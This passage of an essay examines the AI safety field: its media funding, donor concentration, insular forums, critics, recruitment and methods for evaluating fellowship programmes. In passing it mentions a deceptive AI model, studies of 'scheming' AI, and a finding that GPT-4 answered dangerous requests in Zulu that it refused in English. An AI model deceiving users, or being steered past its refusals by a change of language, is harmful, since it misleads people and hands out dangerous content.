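Crosson's answer addresses the accusation that FLI ordered the story, but funders can influence coverage without giving orders. They decide that newspapers should have more reporters on AI and fewer on, say, housing, and a programme about the dangers of AI will attract applicants who already worry about them. NBC should have disclosed the funding when it published the story. Readers can allow for a connection they are told about, but if it comes out only after a complaint, even accurate reporting looks suspicious.

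OpenAI has bought TBPN, a technology talk show. According to The Decoder, the show will keep its editorial independence but report to OpenAI's head of communications. Owning a programme gives a company far more power over it than Tarbell's funders have over a fellow at NBC. In September OpenAI (2026) also announced support for journalism students and news organisations, beginning with two American journalism schools.

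### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of this publicity argue that it draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. An essay in *Undark* adds that AI companies have a motive to warn of a hypothetical disaster, because doing so requires them to give up much less than fixing the harm they cause now.

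*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments recruited only Americans, and the other recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

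Reading about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently change their opinion of present harms. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did support the critics, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third, larger experiment found a small change in the opposite direction.

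This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias. But the participants were paid members of a survey panel who answered after one short exposure, and years of such headlines might affect people differently. More importantly, participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software, and a foundation has to divide a limited budget. Testing the critics' claim about institutions would require comparing how committees spent their time, or foundations their money, before and after extinction became a popular subject.

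The House of Lords has warned policymakers not to let fears of an apocalypse distract them from more immediate dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### What polls can show

Americans have become more worried about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. It was still 50% in June 2025.

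Either campaigning or new AI products could explain the rise in concern. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement all appeared within those eight months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves. Someone who watched ChatGPT write a passable business letter might have begun to worry about work without ever hearing of MIRI, and Pew's question covers every kind of worry, including jobs, fraud and cheating at school. Concern then stayed level for two years while MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI expanded their campaigns. This suggests that the products raised concern more than the campaigners did, although concern might have fallen without the campaigns.

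Support for regulation is even broader. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. Almost nobody opposes safety rules in the abstract, so this is little evidence of which laws people would support or what they would give up to get them. MIRI's plan depends on voters who care enough about AI to choose a candidate because of it, and neither question measures how many do.

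## Paying for the field and keeping it open to disagreement

Most of the organisations that teach, train and campaign about advanced AI depend on donations. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its grants have helped the field grow quickly, but one donor's mistake or change of mind could now force many organisations to close at once. This dependence also gives many people a reason to be careful about whom they criticise.

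### Where the money comes from

Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A member of its capacity-building team writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, so each handled about $14 million on average. For comparison, Campos and Schiff estimate that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million in total by 2023. The team's best-known recipients include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, Constellation, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups.

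| Funder | Source of its money | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Over $150 million in 2025 from one of its three main AI teams |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | About $34 million in 2025, most of it for AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Mainly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum | The gift was worth about $665 million |
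| Long-Term Future Fund | Many individual donors | Usually several million dollars a year |
| AI companies | Customers and investors | They pay their own safety staff and fellows; no reliable total |

Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field, so any figure for Coefficient's share is rough. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* counts more than $205 million from Coefficient since January 2024 for "navigating transformative AI", or about $100 million a year. That total looks too small to include the capacity-building grants. If it excludes them, Coefficient gave about $250 million in 2025. Other donors probably gave between $60 million and $170 million, which would make Coefficient's share of the philanthropic money roughly 60% to 80%. Its share of all spending on AI safety is lower, because the companies also spend a lot on their own safety teams.

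This system can work very well for the people it favours. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, paused his doctorate and went through MATS. He then used money from AI safety donors to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says the first grant removed his worries about whether changing careers was financially responsible. A university might have taken years to decide to back him.

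But the sources of money are less separate than they look. An organisation may have grants from four charities, all of which Coefficient funds.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion. Some of the money went to computer science professors, who used it to buy time away from teaching. Shazeda Ahmed, who was studying the AI safety community, told Hendrix that the professors thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024).

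In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and the exchange couldn't pay. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Anyone who had relied on a promised grant to hire staff now had to pay their salaries without it.

People who had already received their grants risked having to return them. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away while insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong, because that money should have gone to its creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, everything FTX and its foundation had given it the year before. The bankruptcy managers also went to court for information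 about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants, but paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how to respond. A second funder helps less in a crisis if the same crisis leads it to slow its own spending.

Small charities could have waited for the money to arrive before spending it, though it would be unfair to blame them for missing a fraud that professional investors also missed.

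### What a main donor will not fund

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew funding from several subjects that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the possible sentience of AI systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the announcement of the change was misleading. He said that an organisation associated with an excluded subject or group now lost funding for all its work, however good the rest was.

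Habryka believed that almost nobody who had shaped the field's early ideas, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, could still get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. He also said the foundation avoided policy groups that were even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. According to him, no one ever tells grantees to avoid controversy, but they get less money if they don't avoid it.

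Habryka had an obvious interest, since Lightcone was one of the organisations that could no longer get this funding. He had pieced together the claim about politics from things he had heard, and he later added exceptions to his list of people. His account of how grantees learn caution is plausible, but an outsider can hardly test it, because an organisation that withheld criticism to protect its grant looks just like one that had none.

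Coefficient's own research supports part of Habryka's complaint. In its 2023 survey of 329 people in or near the field, 11% listed Yudkowsky's writing among the four biggest influences on their careers, and 5% listed Lightcone. If he is right about the funding, the foundation stopped paying for some of the things that had brought its grantees into the field. That may still have been the right decision, since something that influenced people in 2012 may not be worth funding in 2024.

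Moskovitz doesn't owe anyone a grant, and one embarrassing project can cause trouble for every other organisation he supports. But when one donor provides most of the money, his personal limits also limit the field. Lightcone and MIRI both survived by finding other donors, but they already had admirers. A new organisation with an unpopular idea would find that much harder.

### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

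AI companies can influence safety research most directly by employing the researchers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's papers were reviewed by an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how the work would look. He said researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous complaints about one company, but all AI companies have an incentive to protect their image. Fellowships run by AI companies raise the same concern.

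Independent donors have ties to the companies too. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, as did FTX, which put in about $500 million before FTX collapsed. All three stood to gain if Anthropic did well, even though an organisation that took money from all of them would have seemed to have a good spread of funders.

Anthropic's staff may soon give more than any of them. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Some of this will go to global health and other causes. But if $500 million a year went to AI safety, that would be about twice what Coefficient seems to have given in 2025.

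This would end the field's dependence on Moskovitz, and many of these donors know the subject better than he does. But they would have to judge proposals to investigate their own employer, or to campaign for laws that might reduce the value of their shares. Hundreds of AI company employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so some would do this honestly. The bigger worry is that grantees may drop an awkward proposal before any donor sees it. Donors can reduce the conflict of interest by selling their shares before they start making grants and letting people with no stake in the company choose the recipients. Selling would also protect grantees from a fall in AI share prices, which could shrink several donors' budgets in the same month.

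### Forums in place of journals

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) analysed this community's online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions to understand how it keeps itself going. They argue that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence* and find forums that discuss AI's effect on humanity's future. She might then take a job building language models and spend her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. If she later wins a prize, people with the same background may well have set the question and judged the answers.

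In most sciences, by contrast, a researcher eventually has to satisfy an anonymous reviewer who doesn't share her assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community mixes moral conviction with claims to knowledge, because governments and newspapers now rely on those claims.

The study's main limit is that it describes one community in depth without comparing it to others, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics or the community of AI ethics researchers who criticise it. The critics had also built a small community of their own, for much the same reason. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. She and her co-editor said that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged them from writing about power.

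Defenders of forums usually argue that journals and conferences are too slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Most machine-learning researchers now post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. A good forum post can get detailed criticism within a day, and anyone can read it.

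Speed is only part of the explanation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they were busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the worrying one, because the most useful critic is often someone the author has never thought of talking to.

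Interpretability research has suffered from this. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers rediscover existing methods. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. These researchers want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

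Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the lack of outside checks by searching ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, audit or attack on the paper's main claim. None mentioned one. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that mention one could still be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because independent researchers usually can't repeat an experiment until it is published. It would be fairer to check each paper two years later and to compare alignment with ordinary machine learning. Nine of the ten papers properly discussed their own limitations.

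People in a closed community can still disagree with each other. According to Campos and Schiff, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, that the field was close to a monoculture. But Campos and Schiff also describe lasting disputes over how hard it is to make AI safe and whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who were asked for their own opinions rather than their colleagues', disagreed more than an outsider might expect. Almost all of these disputes assume that advanced AI is coming and could be catastrophic. People who doubt that mostly don't join, so the field hears least from its strongest critics.

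### Gebru and Torres on the field's ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a more radical criticism. Torres spent ten years in the movement they attack, working partly on AI safety. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their 2024 paper as an answer to why building advanced AI became such a dominant goal. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (improving human bodies and minds through technology), the rationalism of LessWrong, effective altruism, and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future).

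Torres told Hendrix that Google and Microsoft invested in advanced AI to make money, but that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the idea from these movements before anyone could see a profit in it. The movements taught that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, which gave believers reason both to build it first and to fear it. On Torres's account, the companies and their safety critics therefore both grew out of these movements.

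Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this project to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the movement's racism and contempt for disabled people survive among those building advanced AI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do to marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be tested properly.

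Ozy Brennan replied in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, that the paper treats very different philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. The history is also a poor guide to whether the danger is real. If an engineer shows that a model deceives its users, that result doesn't depend on what the founder of her institute thinks about immortality. Torres concedes that many people at the AI companies reject these ideologies or have barely heard of them, which makes it harder to explain their actions by the founders' beliefs.

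Torres argues more convincingly that people mean different things by "extinction". Some writers on existential risk count our distant, technologically altered descendants as "humanity", so they might not call the disappearance of our own species extinction. They may also count never reaching that future as a catastrophe. A voter who signs a statement against extinction probably means that she doesn't want her children to die. Organisations that campaign among the public should say which of these they mean.

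The practical disagreement is smaller than the insults make it seem. Gebru and Torres want AI built for specific tasks instead of machines that can do everything, and ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence but leave other AI alone. Torres objects that even the most pessimistic people in AI safety want superintelligence eventually, but both sides could still support the same law this year.

### Who gets in

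People within the field also criticise whom it recruits and what newcomers learn. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that some newcomers are confused by the arguments for AI risk but accept the conclusion anyway. They are likely to choose useless research projects, and they make poor advocates when a machine-learning researcher raises an obvious objection. It also considers the opposite view, that someone can do useful work without an independent opinion on why it matters. That may be true of an engineer with a good supervisor, but whoever chooses the project needs such an opinion.

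Newcomers have often relied on the same few writers. In Coefficient's 2023 survey, Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions between them from 329 people. Most of the six have close ties to effective altruism or LessWrong, so an idea they all overlooked could go unnoticed for a long time, even if readers didn't believe everything they read.

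Recruitment also depends heavily on friendships. Three of the people profiled by Coefficient's staff member came through student circles at Harvard. One of them thinks he got his job at Redwood Research partly because he had talked to its chief executive in a hot tub at a retreat. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to assess than strangers from the internet. Hiring people you know is sensible for a team of five, but if every team does it, talented people without connections may never get a first job.

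Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, according to Coefficient's staff member. Newcomers now more often discover the subject directly. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and computer science departments that used to regard alignment as fringe now have plenty of students who want to work on it. These newcomers have more varied backgrounds, but they still apply to many of the same funders.

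The field's geography has changed less, and it is still concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory of local groups, lists one in Tokyo that meets monthly to study new papers and a Spanish-language community that runs courses and meetings. A reading group is an easy way to start, but a member in Bogotá or Nairobi who wants a mentor and a salary will often have to move or work online at awkward hours.

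The field loses knowledge as well as people this way. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered dangerous requests in Zulu that it refused in English. Someone who speaks Zulu is more likely to think of trying that. Ahmed argues more broadly that rules designed in the United States tend to cause problems when other countries copy them.

### Safeguards

An organisation can work out how long it would survive the loss of its main donor:

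*Months of survival = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income that would remain)*

Suppose a charity spends $100,000 a month and one donor provides $70,000 of it. If that donor leaves, the charity needs $630,000 in reserves to keep spending at the same rate for nine months. Grants that have been promised but not paid don't count as reserves, nor does money that a bankruptcy court might reclaim. MIRI's experience suggests that reserves can protect an unpopular organisation. Large gifts in 2021 helped it go about six years without a public fundraiser, and in that time it abandoned its main research programme and began calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

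Several funders are better than one, as long as their wealth comes from different sources. A founder should ask what would make them all stop giving at once. Refusing a large donor's money also leaves less of the other donors' money for everyone else. Habryka says that METR, which tests AI models, and the Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of personal connections between the staff. They therefore took a large share of what the other donors had to give.

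Publishing conflicts of interest takes little effort, but the field hasn't always done it. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to leave out or play down their links with effective altruism. Disclosure also protects less than people might expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the estimators didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it. So a grantmaker whose partner works for an applicant should disclose the relationship and also leave the decision to someone else.

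Some funders have paid their critics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller than people in the field usually think. The contest shows that the foundation was willing to reward disagreement, but not that it changed any grants as a result. It could do better by naming any it did change. Essay prizes also suit critics who already know the field's vocabulary. A sociologist or an experienced chip engineer might need a year's salary and a promise that nobody will edit their conclusions. Transformer was getting most of its money from Coefficient when it published its article on insularity, and it told readers so. This suggests that the foundation can tolerate at least moderate criticism.

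Outside review would be most useful for the research itself. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to claims about safety. In a trial on eight papers, separate ratings agreed well, scoring 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can therefore apply the code consistently, but it is too early to know whether doing so catches mistakes.

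A laboratory that adopts such a code alone will publish more slowly than its rivals, so few have a reason to go first. Having one dominant funder could help here. Coefficient could require every research group it supports to have its most important results checked by someone outside the field, and it could pay for the checks. A week of an outside statistician's time at $150 an hour would cost about $6,000 per paper.

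## Measuring whether a programme worked

Coefficient Giving's staff justify much of their spending on courses, fellowships and student groups with the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher takes a few months off to persuade an equally talented friend to work on AI safety, and the friend does so for the rest of her career. Her career's work far outweighs the few months of research he lost, so he has almost doubled his lifetime contribution. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues on this basis that many recent hires at research and policy organisations would achieve more by founding or joining a field-building organisation.

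The size of the gain depends on how able the recruits are, how long it takes to find them, and how many would have come anyway:

*Net gain in years = (recruits × ability relative to the recruiter × share who would not have come anyway × years each one works) − years the recruiter gives up*

An organiser might give up two years of research to bring in ten people as able as she is, each of whom works for ten years. If one in ten would not have come without her, the net gain is eight years of work. If the recruits are also only half as able as she is, the net gain is three years. If they are equally able but only one in fifty would not have come without her, there is no net gain.

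### Ability, cost and the work given up

Recruiting can certainly be cheap. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* puts the cost of that course at about £440 a student.

Recruits' ability is harder to judge, because a course takes strangers, whereas the researcher in the example knows his friend. After a 2024 course, BlueDot identified its strongest participants by asking facilitators for names and checking who had missed no more than one session. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls these measures "highly lossy proxies for impact" and says both missed some excellent participants.

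The value of the direct work people give up to do field-building is mostly a matter of opinion. Coefficient's staff member admits having no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks anyone who advised against working on MATS in its early days was badly wrong, but he doesn't know how many of the recent hires could run such a programme. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wants researchers to spend more time on field-building without leaving research. That seems the safer advice, because a fellowship may have one fewer mentor if a researcher quits research to run it.

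Recruits also give up the work they would otherwise have done. One reader had met dozens of people with experience in public health, feeding the homeless and similar work who seemed to be under pressure to switch to AI. A nurse who becomes a mediocre AI policy analyst counts as a gain for the field, even though the switch may leave everyone else worse off.

### What people say influenced them

Most of the evidence on the counterfactual effect comes from asking people. In Coefficient's 2023 survey, 329 people listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. 60% named something that Coefficient's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course, probably because the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when both were small.

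Coefficient found its respondents informally, partly through field-building organisations, so it was less likely to reach, for example, a machine-learning professor who became worried about AI on her own and never went to a retreat. Coefficient also ran the survey itself, which may have reminded people of projects it funded. Its staff say they try to correct for both problems when they use the results.

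Even with a better sample, it would be hard to assign credit. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, but he also credits his first grant, people who encouraged him and Apollo's first donors. Each may have been necessary. If each claims full credit for Apollo, donors who add up the claims will count it four times.

Other people say a programme only got them into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who now makes grants at Coefficient, thinks that without a career grant and GovAI's fellowship he would probably still have reached AI governance, but much later and less well prepared.

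### What happened to the alumni

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 training programmes publish about their results. She is a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety and had not attended any of the programmes. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measures before a cohort began, and none had published a comparison with people who did not attend. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertisements. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had not published an impact report.

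MATS has been more open than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed its alumni, and 46% replied. Of those, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, although those who said "possibly" might have published anyway. In addition, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most important result, because such keen applicants would probably have found another way into the field. This goes a little too far, since a keen applicant may still be unable to find a mentor.

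A later survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, is harder to interpret. It got 123 replies, according to the same unsigned website that analysed the programme's selection process. About 64% of the 106 people in the analysis had published something since the programme. In the website's table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort were at an AI safety organisation, but the text below it gives a range that starts at 50%. The table also shows at least half of every cohort at a frontier lab. These shares add up to more than 100%, so either people ticked several boxes or a column is mislabelled. According to the website, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the figures are best read as upper limits.

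When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills benefit the field as well as the fellow, but a stronger CV may only help the fellow win a job that someone equally good would otherwise have got.

Surveys miss people who don't reply, so for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal. About 80% of them appeared to be working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional. When a reader asked how he had defined AI safety work, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

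Clay estimates that his profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. People who left the field may well have removed the fellowship from their profiles. If everyone he couldn't find had left, the share still in the field would be between 27% and 40%. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing people. He found that 139 of the 647 alumni in his data had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can count the same person as a success.

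BlueDot made a before-and-after comparison for its 2022 course. It had received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, of whom it judged that 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024 the number was 123. BlueDot used application forms, online profiles and a survey to decide how much of the increase it had caused:

- 20 people had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.
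- 85 people had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot believes it helped them do so sooner and work better once they arrived.

This is a sensible way to divide them, and BlueDot deserves credit for not claiming all 105. But its own staff made the judgement, and people who apply to a course on AI alignment are probably more open to the subject than their career plans suggest. The whole field was also growing fast in those years, as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found. BlueDot could have searched online for the 108 applicants it did not accept, to see how many had also entered the field.

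BlueDot Impact is less careful in its advertising. It says on a job board that hundreds of its graduates now work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't say how many had such jobs before taking a course.

AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, paid outsiders to assess it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin give several estimates of the share of participants who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. The lowest, 1.6%, assumes the camp had no effect on anyone who didn't answer the survey. They prefer 7.9%, and think the camp would turn between 5% and 10% of participants into AI safety researchers if it continued unchanged. To avoid relying on the survey, they also traced 101 people from three camps and judged whether those who did more safety research afterwards would have done so without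 the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclose that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp.

BlueDot's 20 people are about 6% of the 342 it accepted, close to the figure for the camp. That similarity is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on somebody's guess about what another person would have done without the programme.

### Finding a fair comparison

Evaluators can replace that guess by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. The cheapest method is to follow up rejected applicants. One reader of Thomas-Walters's audit suggested paying each of them $50 to say what they are doing now. This comparison would make the programme look more effective than it was, because it presumably rejected the weaker applicants. If the rejected applicants still did just as well as the fellows, that would suggest the programme had little effect.

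Thomas-Walters prefers to compare people just above and just below the admission cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 3.0 out of 4. An applicant with 3.1 is barely different from one with 2.9, but only the first gets in. If 80% of the people just above the line work in AI safety eighteen months later, and 60% of those just below it do, the programme probably raised the chance of working in the field by about 20 percentage points. Researchers also use this method to study grants for young scientists and programmes for start-ups.

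The method works only if scores near the cutoff are a poor guide to who is better, and there is some evidence that they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings shifted by more than a point out of ten, and the two people who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

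Small cohorts are a serious problem because they make estimates imprecise. With 60 people on each side of the line, the true value of the 20-point difference in the example could easily be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Ten programmes of that size could narrow the range to between 15 and 25 points by pooling their data, but they would learn less about each programme.

MATS is also an awkward case because its mentors make the final choice, regardless of applicants' scores. It could instead compare its fellows with the people on its waiting list, leaving out any who later got a place. Some of the remaining people will have joined Pivotal or a company fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next programme rather than no programme at all.

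Randomising some admissions would be more convincing. A programme with 100 places could admit its 80 clear favourites and draw lots among the next 40 candidates for the remaining 20 places. Some readers thought it unfair that a strong candidate might be rejected by chance. But if the organisers can't tell the strongest of those 40 from the weakest, they are already choosing partly by luck, and a lottery would at least make that explicit.

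No AI safety fellowship appears to have published the results of any of these comparisons. In the closest study Thomas-Walters found, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) compared people who had attended effective altruism conferences with people who hadn't, but did not use the organisers' admission decisions. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, published its own assessment after reading the audit and says it will try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

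Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, defended his programme in the comments, saying that Coefficient had investigated its impact in detail several times but never released the results. He opposed randomising because mentors are volunteers who want the best fellows they can get, and because he thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to waste a cohort. Thomas-Walters replied that this was a reason to study past applicants, which would not affect mentors. She is right, and the outcomes after eighteen months can already be collected for most of MATS's cohorts.

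Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a better objection. He agreed that the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants are much alike, but said the bootcamp mostly exists for the best three, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants near the cut-off doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data, though Hobbhahn's account of Apollo suggests that a programme can sometimes matter a great deal to a very strong fellow. So a funder could use a comparison at the cut-off to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to decide whether the programme should exist.

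Even a perfect comparison of applicants cannot show whether a programme enlarged the field. If a fellow gets a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken, the programme has changed the fellow's career without adding to the field. An evaluator could ask hiring managers whom they would have hired instead. Only 80,000 Hours seems to have come close to measuring this, by noting that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employer was not otherwise considering.

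### A hypothetical cost per researcher

The cost of adding one researcher to the field depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered it anyway:

*Cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share who enter the field × share of those who would not have entered otherwise)*

A hypothetical fellowship spends $27,000 per fellow, counting only stipends and computing, and 80% of its fellows enter AI safety. These figures are assumptions, though they resemble those in Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*.

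| Share of entrants who would not have entered otherwise | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|
| One in three | $101,250 |
| About one in five, as BlueDot judged for its 2022 course | About $177,000 |
| One in ten | $337,500 |

These are minimum costs, because the programme also has to pay for staff, offices and housing. If the full cost were twice as high, every figure would double. The figures would double again if half of the additional researchers took jobs that someone equally good would have filled. The lowest figure would then be $405,000, excluding the researcher's salary.

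The formula also leaves out speed, which Kidd says is the main thing MATS provides. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows enter the field, and only eight of them would not have entered otherwise. If those eight each work for ten years, the field gains 80 years of work. If the other 72 each arrive one year early, it gains another 72. A programme that mostly speeds people up can therefore be worth nearly twice what one would estimate from its cost per additional researcher, provided that they really do arrive a year early.

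### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to compare very different programmes using a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year. This is one year of full-time work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

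*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple hypothetical programme that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That comes to 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for the group, which is 58 research years per million dollars.

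The Center then made the case more realistic. It estimated the chance of each career, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. It adjusted for ability and for the relevance of each research topic. It also allowed for people leaving AI and for lower productivity early and late in a career, and it treated research as worth 20% less for each year of delay.

| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million before adjusting for time, productivity and people leaving | Research years per $1 million after adjusting |
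|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
| The Center's own summer course | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Funding an exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | Not given | 170 |
| Funding an exceptional doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | Not given | 35 |

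Atlas did worst because it cost so much per student and its students were furthest from doing research. The final adjustments lowered the student group's result least because some of its members were already doctoral students.

The results are most sensitive to assumptions about how relevant research topics are compared with one another. The Center counts some topics as worthless for safety and others as ten or a hundred times as useful as adversarial robustness. It admits that the difference between two reasonable views on this could change a programme's result by a factor of a thousand. A student group that scores 140 on one view could score 0.14 on another, and surveying its alumni would not settle which is right. The discount for delay also matters. If research became more valuable with time, perhaps because it needs more advanced models to study, the student group would fall to joint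 last among the four student programmes.

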